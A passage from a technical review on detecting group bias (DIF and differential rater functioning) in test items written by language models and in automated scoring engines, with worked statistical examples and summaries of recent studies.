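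Every template has features that the program can vary. The designers expect some of these, called radicals, to change the difficulty, and others, called incidentals, to make no difference. In one first-grade template, children put objects in order of size. The direction of the order is a radical, because sorting from largest to smallest goes against the habit of linking larger objects with larger numbers. The choice of objects in the picture is meant to be an incidental.

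In simplified form, the model for one feature is:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − dF + gG + hFG

F is 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it does not, and G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. The coefficient d is how much harder the feature makes the item for the reference group, and g is the difference between the groups on items without the feature. The test is whether h differs from zero, which would mean that the feature changes the difficulty by a different amount for each group. Sonnleitner and colleagues call this differential radical functioning, which does not involve raters.

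Unlike testing each item separately, this approach pools the answers to all items that share a feature, so each comparison rests on more data. It also points to a possible cause, which the designers can change before they generate more items. But it can find only problems connected with features that somebody has listed. A language model does not supply such a list, so developers would have to label the topics, settings and other features of its items themselves.

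In the Luxembourg data, group differences were common for features of the mathematics itself. In 11 of the 24 templates on numbers and operations, at least one such feature affected difficulty differently for boys and girls. In one template, children drew dots on mushrooms until they reached a given total. Girls found this easier than boys did when the total was 10, but not when it was 5. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair, because the test should measure how well children work with larger numbers. Sonnleitner and colleagues suggest that girls may rely more on counting, which is slower but more dependable.

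Differences due to the picture or story are harder to defend. Changing this context often changed how difficult items were for pupils in general. On numbers and operations, it changed the difficulty in six of seven templates in grade 1 and seven of eight in grade 3, but in only two of eight in grade 5. In each of the two domains, the effect also depended on migration background in 8 of the 24 templates. It depended on the language pupils spoke at home in far fewer templates. Sonnleitner and colleagues take this as a sign that cultural background can affect how pupils understand a picture, whatever their language skills.

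That reading is plausible, but the items were designed to need little language, so home language had little chance to matter. On a test with long passages, the pattern could reverse.

Some of the differences are probably false alarms too. At the 5% level, a template with three context comparisons has about a 14% chance of showing at least one difference where none exists, so 24 such templates would produce three or four false alarms for each background variable. On average, a background variable was linked to context differences in 4.3 templates for numbers and operations and 5.4 for space and shape. The eight templates with differences linked to migration background stand out more, but the individual findings need to be replicated with new items.

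Sonnleitner and colleagues found no common theme among the contexts involved, so they could not turn the results into rules for choosing fairer pictures.

### Group differences without a clear DIF test

The least favorable result for generated items comes from personality testing, where people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. In *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write 45 statements for each of three traits: learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation. They compared these with 126 human-written statements in a pilot with 686 people for the American Institutes for Research. A "much larger proportion" of the generated statements than of the human-written ones were flagged for demographic differences. Native and non-native English speakers also responded differently to the generated statements.

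It is unclear whether the flags reflect DIF. Belwalkar and colleagues do not report the number of flags, the method, or whether they compared people with the same level of the trait. If they made no such comparison, the flags may reflect impact instead. For example, women might agree more often than men with a statement about managing emotions because they score higher on self-regulation, in which case the statement would be working as intended. About 93% of the sample reported English as their first language, which leaves fewer than 50 people for the language comparison.

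The comparison also favored the human-written statements, which Belwalkar and colleagues took from published scales that had already done well in testing. The generated statements were new, and reviewers judged that about 20% of them did not measure the intended trait at all. Such statements may well reflect other differences between groups. A fairer comparison would use new statements from both sources, or give both the same round of testing and selection first.

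The pilot does suggest that instructions to the model are not enough to prevent the problem. In *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow report that the team's prompts defined each trait, named the target population and purpose, and included good practice for writing items. The team also revised the prompt after a first attempt, but statistical flags still appeared.

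Ouazzani (2026), in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, examined regional effects on the first part of the Certified Internal Auditor exam, which people take around the world. The AI-assisted items were easier than the traditional ones. They discriminated about as well, but fewer of their wrong answers attracted test takers. The gap in difficulty remained after Ouazzani accounted for differences between regions.

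This result means that regional differences in performance do not explain why AI-assisted items were easier, but accounting for region does not test for DIF. An individual item could still be unusually hard for people in one region compared with equally able people elsewhere. If other items were unusually easy for people in that region, the average gap between AI-assisted and traditional items would hardly change.

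### What happens to a flagged item

Items flagged for DIF are reviewed before any are changed or dropped. According to Naismith and colleagues, staff following the Duolingo manual revise or retire an item only if its DIF is large and they can find no defensible reason for it.

Under this rule, the conductivity questions from the Polish study would probably be kept. TIMSS itself tests conductivity, and two of the three questions came from TIMSS. If boys know more about the topic than girls with the same overall science ability, the questions measure a real difference in something pupils are supposed to learn. However, GPT-4o repeatedly generated questions about conductivity, and a test with too many of them would favor boys even if reviewers could defend each one.

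*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) provides some support for looking at content before assuming bias. It describes language models that predict DIF from an item's wording. Most of the words linked to DIF seemed to reflect content the test was meant to cover. For example, words linked to DIF in favor of girls, such as "summarize," tended to appear in writing items. This is probably because the test had only a few writing items, so the overall score mostly measured other skills, as with the geometry questions in Zieky's example. DIF that comes from intended content may be why reviewers often struggle to explain a flag. But the models were trained on human-written items that had passed strict reviews, so they may miss even obvious bias in generated ones.

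When reviewers cannot explain an item's DIF, what happens to the item depends on how large the DIF is. The manual gives no numerical boundary between minor and large DIF, so the outcome can depend on the choice of cut-offs. For instance, the DIF in the four flagged questions in Poland was moderate by one set of cut-offs and large by another.

The case for keeping a doubtful item is also weaker when a language model can write another in seconds than when a specialist spent a day writing it. The replacement will still need review and trials with test takers. If the prompt or template caused the original problem, staff need to fix that first, or the new item may have the same fault.

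## What DIF analysis misses in a generated item bank

Rules for handling flagged items are useful only if DIF analysis flags the right ones. When a language model has written most of an item bank, the analysis can miss some kinds of bias completely, and some of the items it flags are fair.

### A bias that every item shares

Suppose one model writes every item on a test, and its writing makes each item harder for one focal group than it should be, perhaps because the passages rely on a familiarity with American life that the group lacks. If every item is 0.3 logits harder for the group (a logit is one unit of log-odds), a member who should have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly has about a 43% chance.

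The Rasch model, which is the two-parameter model with every discrimination set to 1, shows why DIF analysis finds nothing. For the reference group:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

For the focal group, the difficulty of every item is b + 0.3:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − (b + 0.3) = (θ − 0.3) − b

A focal-group member with ability θ therefore does as well as a reference-group member whose ability is 0.3 lower. The software estimates ability from the answers alone, so its estimate for the focal-group member is 0.3 too low. Analysts then match that person with reference-group members who really are 0.3 less able. The matched groups do equally well on every item, so no item shows DIF and the entire bias looks like impact.

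If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the focal group loses 0.3 standard deviations. On the Duolingo English Test's scale, that would be six or seven points, more than the standard error of 4.38. Retaking the test would not help, because the new items would have the same bias.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either, because test-takers' answers alone can't establish a common ability scale for the two groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows this formally.

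The argument assumes that the bias is the same on every item and that the matching variable comes only from those items. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the bias varied from 0 to 0.6 logits around an average of 0.3, DIF analysis would measure each item's difference from that average. The fair items would seem to favor the focal group by 0.3 logits, and the most biased items to disadvantage it by the same amount. A difference of that size is about 0.7 on the ETS scale, which falls in category A (negligible).

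Mixing in other items helps somewhat. If the biased items made up a quarter of the matching score, roughly three quarters of the bias would show up as DIF. But that is only about 0.5 on the ETS scale, so an analyst checking items one at a time would probably pass all the biased items.

Methods that choose their own anchors depend on most items being fair. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five Rasch items, three of them fair and two favoring the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. One common rule picks the ability scale that makes the total DIF as small as possible. In the Rasch model, this sets the median DIF effect to zero, which is correct here. If one of the fair items also favored the focal group by 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the two remaining fair items would seem biased against the focal group. Wallin and Huang list DIF that is widespread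 or mostly in one direction as an unsolved problem for these methods.

None of the DIF studies of generated items described above reports a bias shared across items, but checking items individually is a poor way to look for one. A better way is to include anchor items from another source and compare the two sets as wholes. Wallin and Huang note that an analyst can tell from the answers how items function relative to one another. The analyst can therefore learn, for example, that the generated items are 0.3 logits harder for the focal group than the human-written ones are, but not which set is biased.

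The Polish study already has the data to test for bias shared by the generated questions. Muszyński and colleagues matched pupils on the TIMSS and generated questions together, so the ability estimates would have absorbed about half of any such bias. Matching on the TIMSS questions alone would leave all of it visible. By a rough calculation, the average gender difference between the two sets would have a standard error below 0.1 logits within each subject. A shared gender bias of 0.3 logits would therefore be easy to detect, even though the study was far too small to detect it in any single question.

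Anchor items must themselves be fair, and a poor choice can badly distort the results. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students on a 13-item exam. With the first item as the anchor, almost every other item seems to differ in difficulty between the groups. An automatic rule picks a different anchor that concentrates the differences in a few items, but this still relies on most items being fair. Human-written anchors also cost money and become less secure the more often people see them. They may share the generated items' bias too, since language models learn from text that people wrote.

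Test makers can also check scores against something outside the test, such as university grades. If speakers of one L1 regularly get better grates than other students with the same English score, the test may be underestimating their English. This check takes years, covers only students whom a university admitted, and relies on grades that depend on much besides English. If English scores correlated 0.3 with grades, a bias of 0.3 standard deviations in the scores would appear as a grade difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that difference half the time would take almost 900 students from each group.

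### Too few answers per item

DIF analysis can also miss a bias that affects only one item if too few people have answered it. If the item in the earlier Mantel-Haenszel example had 100 answers instead of 400 and the same MH D-DIF of −1.09, z would be only about 1.1 and the item would pass as category A.

A large item bank is likely to leave few responses per item, although a Duolingo (2024) report on scoring explains that a very large bank helps keep a short test secure. *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (2024) gives figures for two vocabulary tasks on Duolingo's free practice test. The first, in which people decide whether a word is real or was made up by a neural network, has 3,290 items and uses 18 per session. The second, which tests vocabulary in context, has 585 items and uses 9 per session.

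If people complete 100,000 sessions and the software uses all items equally often, each real-or-fake item gets about 550 answers and each context item about 1,540. Speakers of an L1 that accounts for 2% of sessions would give about 11 answers per real-or-fake item and 31 per context item.

An analyst can put an item with a value of exactly 1.5 in category C only if the standard error is no more than about 0.3, because the value must also be significantly greater than 1. Based on the Mantel-Haenszel example, this takes about 280 answers from the focal group, even with an unlimited reference group. The practice test would need about 900,000 sessions to collect that many focal-group answers for each context item, and 2.6 million for each real-or-fake item.

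School tests with far more data have the same difficulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, by Hotaka Maeda and Yikai Lu, uses items that students in 20 US states and territories answered over ten years. Each item had an average of about 1,300 students of each sex, and the typical standard error for the gender comparison was 0.27. Only 4,682 of the 42,180 items had the minimum of 100 Native American students needed for a comparison with White students, and the typical standard error for that comparison was 0.47. With a standard error that large, an item would need a DIF value of almost 1.8 to count as large.

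Testing thousands of items makes real DIF even harder to distinguish from chance. With 3,290 fair items and no correction, about 165 would show significant DIF by chance in each comparison of two groups. Holm's correction removes most of these false alarms, but the most extreme item then needs a z of about 4.3 to be significant. With a standard error of 0.51, as in the Mantel-Haenszel example, that requires a DIF estimate of about 2.2.

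Combining answers across related items can make DIF easier to detect. Suppose 20 items come from the same prompt, and each has 100 answers and a DIF estimate with a standard error of about 1. Individually, these estimates are almost useless for finding DIF. If the items are independent, however, the average of the estimates has a standard error of about 0.23, so an average DIF of −0.6 would be clearly significant and the analyst would know to examine the prompt. The Luxembourg study did something similar when it tested features of its templates instead of individual items.

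The analyst can also use the family average to improve the estimate for each item, a technique called partial pooling. Wallin and Huang describe it for small groups of people, but it works the same way for families of items. Suppose the family averages −0.2 and the true values of its items have a standard deviation of 0.4. An item with an estimate of −1.09 and a standard error of 1.02 then gets this weight:

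0.4² / (0.4² + 1.02²) = 0.13

The item's new estimate is −0.2 + 0.13 × (−1.09 + 0.2) = −0.32. This estimate is more accurate on average, but less accurate for the rare item that has a serious problem of its own. For example, a single question about cricket in an otherwise fair family would probably pass the DIF check.

Duolingo researchers already use a related approach, described in *AutoIRT* (2024), to estimate the difficulty of new items from their features, with few or no answers. An analyst could try to estimate DIF the same way, but would need features relevant to the groups being compared. The features in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* include how often a word occurs in American English. Word frequency is a good general guide to difficulty, but it gives little help in predicting which rare English words Spanish speakers know because Spanish has similar ones.

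### Near-duplicates

Language models often repeat a question with small changes. In the Polish study, about 10% of the generated questions were close duplicates, mostly from prompts with one example question or none. The researchers removed duplicates, but some very similar questions still reached the pupils.

Muszyński and colleagues then tested for local dependence. Two questions are locally dependent if the answer to one helps predict the answer to the other even among pupils of equal ability. They could test only the 3,278 pairs that appeared in the same booklet. Four pairs were significantly dependent after correction, and in all four, both questions were generated. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only about a quarter of all possible pairs had two generated questions.

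Two of the pairs were about the area of a rectangle, and in one of these pairs both questions used sides of 8 cm and 5 cm. The other two pairs were about electrical conductivity and had one question in common. One of the conductivity questions, about which of four objects conducts electricity best, had replaced a duplicate that the team removed.

The questions in such a cluster can each have too little DIF to be flagged, even though their biases add up. For example, a 40-question science test might have five questions on conductivity, each 0.4 logits harder for girls than for boys of equal science ability. Each has a DIF of about 0.94 on the ETS scale, so all five are in category A. If the questions are of medium difficulty, girls would lose about a tenth of a point on each, or half a point in total. A single question would have to lower girls' chance of success by 50 percentage points to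 have the same effect, and DIF analysis would almost certainly flag it.

The Polish data are weak evidence of such a pattern. None of the three dependent conductivity questions had significant gender DIF after correction, but their changes in R² were 0.048, 0.026 and 0.021. The first two would count as large under the 2026 cut-offs, if the DIF is real. Muszyński and colleagues do not report whether the dependent questions favored boys, as the three flagged conductivity questions did.

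Clusters also distort the matching variable. If five of 40 questions are 0.4 logits harder for girls, girls' ability estimates fall by only about 0.05 logits, but on a 10-question test the same five would lower them by 0.2. Those five would then seem only half as biased as they are, and the five fair questions would seem to favor girls. The two-parameter model can make this worse because dependence within a cluster tends to inflate discrimination estimates, and questions with higher discrimination count for more in the ability estimate.

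Pooling by family needs care for the same reason. If the answers to five questions have a correlation of 0.3 after accounting for ability, the five provide about as much information as 2.3 independent questions. An analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident about the family's average DIF.

Test makers can limit each test to one or two questions from a cluster. They can also check the whole cluster for DIF as if it were a single item, and Wallin and Huang note that SIBTEST, another established method, can do this. Either step makes the bank less useful than its size suggests, because 50 versions of one question are then only as useful as a few.

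Developers also have to find the clusters. Response data are little help in a large bank because so few people see the same two items. If each session used 18 items chosen at random from a bank of 3,290, a given pair would appear together in about three of every 100,000 sessions. Developers would have to compare the items' texts instead, and similar wording is only a rough sign that the answers will be dependent.

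### Fair items that get flagged

DIF analysis also flags some items that measure exactly what they should. The best evidence is Maeda and Lu's word lists, which rank words from mathematics and English items for grades 3 to 11 by how much each contributed to the predicted DIF.

Many of the words were ordinary school vocabulary. "Narrator" and "evidence" were linked to DIF in favor of girls, while "decimal," "hour" and "rounded" were mostly linked to DIF in favor of boys or between ethnic groups. "Equation" and "multiplication" were linked to DIF in favor of Black students over White students with the same overall score, but a mathematics test cannot drop multiplication for that reason.

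As in Zieky's example of algebra and geometry, the mix of content can determine which items get flagged. Suppose that, relative to boys, girls do 0.6 logits better on writing items than on other language items, and that 20% of the items test writing. Matching on the total score raises girls' estimated ability by 0.12, so the writing items seem to favor girls by 0.48 and the others seem to favor boys by 0.12. These differences are 1.1 and 0.3 on the ETS scale, so only the writing items could reach category B. If writing made up 80% of the test, the other items would be in category B instead, even though the students and the questions were the same.

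Removing every flagged item could also seriously damage a test. From the figures in Maeda and Lu's study, one would expect about a quarter of the items to show at least moderate DIF between English learners and other students, and 9% to show it by gender. These items had been through fairness reviews, and many of the differences probably reflect what the tests are meant to measure.

Differences in curriculum don't explain why the names "John," "Karen" and "Aaron" were linked to DIF in favor of White students. But these links are only correlations, so changing a name might not reduce the DIF. Some of the other words on the lists, such as "a" and "two," look like noise.

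The statistical model can also cause false alarms. Wallin and Huang cite research showing that the usual symmetrical S-curve can create artificial DIF when the true curve is asymmetrical. In an application to TIMSS, a more flexible curve removed some of the DIF.

Matching on a narrower score, such as the writing score alone, removes DIF that comes from the mix of skills. However, that score is based on fewer items, so it is less reliable and the matching is less accurate. Test makers also still have to decide which skills belong on the test.

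### Predicting DIF without test takers

All of these analyses need answers from people, so some test takers may see an unfair item before anyone can flag it. A reliable way to predict DIF would be valuable.

Maeda and Lu's predictions are a useful starting point, but their accuracy varied a lot between groups. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in DIF predicted from the item text. The standard deviation measures how much DIF varied between items, and the standard error measures how uncertain a typical estimate was.

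| Groups compared | Focal students per item | Standard deviation of DIF | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Asian and White students | 253 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Hispanic and White students | 1,014 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students of lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,404 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Black and White students | 244 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
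| Students with and without disabilities | 324 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| English learners and other students | 438 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Native American and White students | 166 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Small samples explain some of the low values. For Native American students, the standard error is larger than the standard deviation, so there was little besides noise to predict. Noise is a weaker explanation for English learners, whose DIF varied the most. Only about a sixth of that variation was measurement error, yet the model predicted just 8% of the variation from the text. This is discouraging for language tests, since English learners are the closest of these groups to L1 groups. The model did not have the reading passages, which may contain some of the causes.

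Prediction might work better with information about students as well as items. *Predicting Differential Item Functioning with Machine Learning* tries this on mathematics and reading items from PISA 2022, an international test of 15-year-olds. Preliminary results suggest that interactive items and items with complex language disadvantage students with little access to technology.

Another approach is to predict what reviewers will decide. Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at ETS in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*. They collected 601 texts that GPT-4 had written for an English test and that reviewers had rejected for various reasons. Experts found fairness problems in 118 of them. Some of these required outside knowledge, such as what Taylor Swift's Eras Tour was, and others might have upset people.

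The best screening method used GPT-4 with sample texts and a prompt that the model had helped to correct. Its F1 score was just under 0.8. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of problem texts that a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But half the texts in this trial had problems, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67. On task types that the researchers had held back, the best F1 score was 0.46, compared with 0.37 for flagging every text.

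Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what screening can do now. A newer system in *Automated item evaluation* (2026) predicts whether a large testing program will accept or reject an item. But any such system learns from reviewers' past decisions. Even if it reproduced their judgement perfectly, it would miss the problem when reviewers could not see why an item was harder for one group.

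Some researchers use language models in place of human respondents. This works for DIF analysis only if the simulated groups differ from each other in the same ways as the real groups. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a 2026 conference study, tested this by having four language models answer a depression questionnaire as people with different demographic backgrounds. Their answers showed gender DIF, but in a different pattern from the human data, so an analyst relying on them would have looked for problems in the wrong questions. A depression questionnaire has no right answers, so the result may not fully apply to ability tests.

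*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) suggests a check for such simulations. In its human data, people's role affects their answers but their gender does not. If simulated men and women answer differently, the difference therefore comes from the model.

More detailed personas do not seem to solve the problem. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the models' errors tended to be larger on questions where giving everyone the average human answer would also produce larger errors (a correlation of 0.71 across 133 questions). Average answers may be enough to estimate difficulty, but DIF analysis depends on how people differ.

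Simulated test takers also tend to be too similar to one another and too good. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes both problems, citing a 1,031-item Brazilian test on which ten models underestimated difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 judged the difficulty of reading and writing items better than the more advanced GPT-5.4, which tended to underestimate it. More advanced models may therefore be worse substitutes for learners unless developers train them to make learners' mistakes.

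A comparison of chatbots with real learners shows how different those mistakes are. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) treated chatbots as the focal group and people as the reference group. Six chatbots each took two tests 20 times. One was a chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the other was the mathematics part of a university entrance exam.

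The chatbots averaged 76% in chemistry, close to the students' 71%. But logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. The chatbots answered one chemistry question correctly 98% of the time, compared with 48% for the students. On another, the chatbots scored 24% and the students 66%.

As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. On the entrance exam, logistic regression flagged no questions in any run. The chemistry test had some false alarms, mainly on three questions that poorly separated strong students from weak ones.

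Two chemistry experts examined the flagged chemistry questions. The chatbots did relatively well where students often have misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did relatively badly on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or several steps of calculation. The first difference is especially important for DIF because a wrong answer can be unfair if it attracts one group more than another, and responses from a chatbot that never chooses that answer can't reveal this.

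The study is limited evidence about simulated learners because Zeinfeld and colleagues did not ask the chatbots to imitate students, and 20 runs of one chatbot are not the same as 20 different people. Developers can also train models on learners' answers. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this with Qwen-3 models so that they answer like test takers at a chosen level of ability. Extending the method to DIF would require training data from each group, and the model might still miss a kind of bias that was absent from the items in that data.

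For now, DIF predictions are most useful for deciding which new items people should review or try out first. Test makers can check the predictions by recording them before a trial and comparing them with the DIF found in people's answers. But this check also needs enough answers from each group, and there may be too few from speakers of less common languages, for whom a substitute for human answers would help most.

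## Differential rater functioning, from human raters to scoring engines

Psychometricians developed methods for detecting DRF in human raters long before scoring engines were common, and most of these methods also work for engines.

### Severity and bias in human raters

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989. As the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) explains, it extends the Rasch model to other parts of the testing situation that affect scores, such as the rater. For two neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4, a common version is:

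log-odds of the higher score = θ − d − s − t

Here θ is the writer's ability, d is the task's difficulty and s is the rater's severity. The threshold t is how hard it is to move up from the lower score to the higher one, and each pair of neighboring scores has its own. Suppose a writer's ability is 1 logit, the task's difficulty is 0 and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.2. If the essay gets either a 3 or a 4, a rater with a severity of 0.5 gives it the 4 about 57% of the time. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 does so about 79% of the time.

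Severity alone is not DRF, because a severe rater lowers everyone's scores. To look for DRF, the analyst adds a term that depends on both the rater and the writer's group:

log-odds of the higher score = θ − d − s − gG − t

G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group, and every rater has their own g. A g of 0.3 means the rater is 0.3 logits harsher on the focal group than on the reference group.

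The analyst can estimate these terms because different raters score some of the same essays. If one rater gives lower scores than another to all the essays they share, that rater is more severe. If one rater's scores are lower only for the focal group's essays, at least one of the two raters has DRF. But most scoring programs collect just one or two ratings per response, which makes DRF harder to detect, as *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* points out.

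Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, applied the model to essays from a 1999 exam for US high school students. Adjusting for the raters' severity would have changed the grades of about 30% of the students, almost always by one grade or less. It would not have affected some groups of students more than others. The similarity across groups is expected if essays reach raters roughly at random, because harsh and lenient raters then balance out over a large group.

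The same study, *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005), looked for gender DRF. It reported that the raters as a whole were neither harsher nor more lenient toward male students, but some individual raters gave male students' essays unexpectedly low or high scores.

Eckes studied a 2002 session of the TestDaF, a German language test for foreign applicants to German universities. Two raters scored each response. In writing, the harshest of the 29 raters was 4.26 logits more severe than the most lenient, about a third of the range of the test takers' ability. Adjusting for rater severity would have changed the final level of 13.5% of test takers in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

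Gender DRF was much smaller. Three of the 29 writing raters and six of the 31 speaking raters differed significantly in their severity toward men and women, some favoring men and others favoring women. None of these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and an overall test was not significant either.

However, chance alone should produce only one or two significant differences among 31 raters. The overall test also treated each rater's results for men and for women as independent, although a rater who is harsher than usual on men must be more lenient than usual on women. Counting one result per rater would make the speaking result highly significant. So a few speaking raters probably did have a gender bias. Eckes notes that a speaker's voice easily conveys their gender.

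A bias that all the raters share is harder to find. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. Eckes attributed these gaps to ability because an earlier review of 165 studies had found a small female advantage of 0.09 standard deviations in essay writing and 0.33 in speech. By a rough calculation, the TestDaF gaps were about 0.16 standard deviations in writing and 0.08 in speaking. They favor women, as in the earlier research, but differ in size, so the comparison can't rule out a modest shared bias in either section. The people in the earlier studies may also have differed from TestDaF test takers.

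### Bias in the use of the middle of the scale

Raters can also treat groups differently without being harsher on either. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, studied centrality, the tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale. Their model places raters on a continuum from strong centrality to a preference for extreme scores. One way to build this into the equation is to multiply the thresholds by a number w:

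log-odds of the higher score = θ − d − s − wt

A w above 1 spreads out the thresholds and makes middle scores more likely. In a DRF analysis, both s and w can depend on the writer's group. The analyst can then distinguish a rater who is harsher on a group from one who gives that group more middle scores.

For example, take a scale from 1 to 4 with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, and a rater whose w is 1 for the reference group and 1.5 for the focal group. The table shows the average score this rater would give, with the writer's ability measured relative to the difficulty of the task and the severity of the rater:

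| Writer's relative ability | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.60 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 3.15 |

If the focal group has as many strong writers as weak ones, its average score doesn't change, so a check of severity alone finds nothing. If most of its writers are strong, the rater will look too severe toward the group. This pattern resembles non-uniform DIF.

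To use any of these models, researchers need to know which group each writer belongs to. *Rater Model Using Signal Detection Theory for Latent Differential Rater Functioning* (2019) instead looks for DRF between latent groups, which the model infers from the scores. This may reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for, but researchers still have to work out what the writers in each group have in common.

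### When one engine scores everyone

A scoring engine is a rater with its own severity, and it can have DRF too. The difficulty is that a single engine often scores every response. For a member of the focal group, the model is then:

log-odds of the higher score = θ − d − s − g − t

If everyone in the focal group were 0.3 logits more able and g were also 0.3 higher, the equation would predict the same scores, so we cannot tell from the engine's scores whether the focal group writes less well or the engine is harsher on it. Scoring more essays does not help, and adding a second engine shows only whether the two engines differ. A bias shared by every generated item causes the same problem in DIF analysis.

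The analyst needs outside information, usually human ratings of some of the same responses. If the focal group is 0.4 logits behind on the engine's scores but only 0.1 behind on the human scores, the engine is 0.3 logits harsher on the group than the human raters. If the human raters are 0.1 logits too harsh on the group, the engine's total bias is 0.4 logits.

Scores from another section of the test can also serve as the outside measure, but they are weaker because people who read equally well may not write equally well, and the difference may depend on their L1.

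This makes human ratings necessary even when a language model can score essays from written instructions alone. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) recommend collecting human ratings for a subset of responses so that test makers can compare human and machine scores for each group.

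### The score-level regression

Many engines produce decimal scores, which are easier to analyze with an ordinary regression than with the many-facet Rasch model. The analyst fits:

M = b₀ + b₁H + b₂G + b₃HG + error

M is the machine score, and G is again 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. H is the measure of response quality, usually a human score. Subtracting a typical score, say 3, from H is helpful because b₂ is then the gap between the groups at that score. The coefficient b₃ is how much the gap changes with each additional point of H.

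For example, if b₂ is −0.15 and b₃ is −0.10, the engine scores the focal group lower than the reference group by 0.05 points at a human score of 2, 0.15 at 3, 0.25 at 4 and 0.35 at 5. A single average would understate the gap for the focal group's strongest writers.

The analyst adds the group term and the interaction one at a time, as in logistic regression for DIF. If neither improves the fit, there is no evidence of DRF relative to the human scores. Errors in the human scores can distort the result, because responses with the same human score may then differ in true quality.

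Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, use a similar regression called the conditional score difference. They predict the machine's error, M − H, from the human score and then add the group. Apart from the missing interaction term, this is the same test, because subtracting H from M lowers b₁ by 1 and does not change b₂.

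They differ in how they report the result. The conditional score difference is the extra share of the variation in M − H that group membership explains, which depends on the size of the group. Suppose the engine takes 0.2 points off every essay from one L1 group, and M − H has a standard deviation of 0.5. Group membership explains about 4% of the variation if half the test takers belong to that group, but less than 1% if only 5% do, even though each member still loses 0.2 points. The coefficient in score points is therefore more informative for speakers of less common languages.

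### Shrinkage and the standardized mean difference

A more common check is the standardized mean difference (SMD), a group's average machine score minus its average human score, in standard deviation units. Loukina and colleagues cite a widely used rule that an SMD with an absolute value above 0.1 needs further investigation. The SMD is easy to calculate, but it does not compare responses of equal quality, so it can flag a group that a DRF check does not, or the reverse.

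Engines tend to pull scores toward the average, because a prediction near the average is the safest one when the evidence is imperfect. Take an engine that shrinks every score according to this rule:

M = H + 0.2(3.2 − H)

A human score of 2 becomes 2.24, a 3 becomes 3.04 and a 4 becomes 3.84, whichever group the writer belongs to, so there is no DRF. But the average score rises from 2.7 to 2.8 in one group and falls from 3.7 to 3.6 in another. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the SMDs are +0.125 and −0.125, and both exceed the threshold in absolute value.

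Loukina and colleagues show the same effect with scores from a real test of spoken English. Their data include equal numbers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish speakers. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters gave German speakers an average score of 3.35 and Japanese speakers an average of 2.29.

The researchers then simulated four engines. Two used the human score plus random noise, one used only random numbers, and the fourth used only the test taker's native country and the country where they took the test. The table also gives the overall score difference, which is the share of the variation in M − H that L1 explains without controlling for quality.

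| Simulated engine | Correlation with human scores | SMD, German speakers | SMD, Japanese speakers | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score, little noise | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2% | Not significant |
| Human score, more noise | 0.83 | −0.13 | 0.11 | 5.8% | Not significant |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.63 | 18.9% | Not significant |
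| Countries only | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.70 | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The engine in the second row had no information about L1, yet its SMDs exceeded 0.1 for both German and Japanese speakers. When Loukina and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which every L1 group had the same distribution of human scores, the SMDs of the first three engines were all below 0.02 in absolute value.

A simple approximation reproduces the figures for these three engines:

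SMD ≈ −(1 − r) × z

Here r is the correlation between machine and human scores, and z is how far the group's average human score lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. German speakers scored about 0.79 standard deviations above average, so an engine with a correlation of 0.83 gives them an SMD of −0.17 × 0.79, or −0.13.

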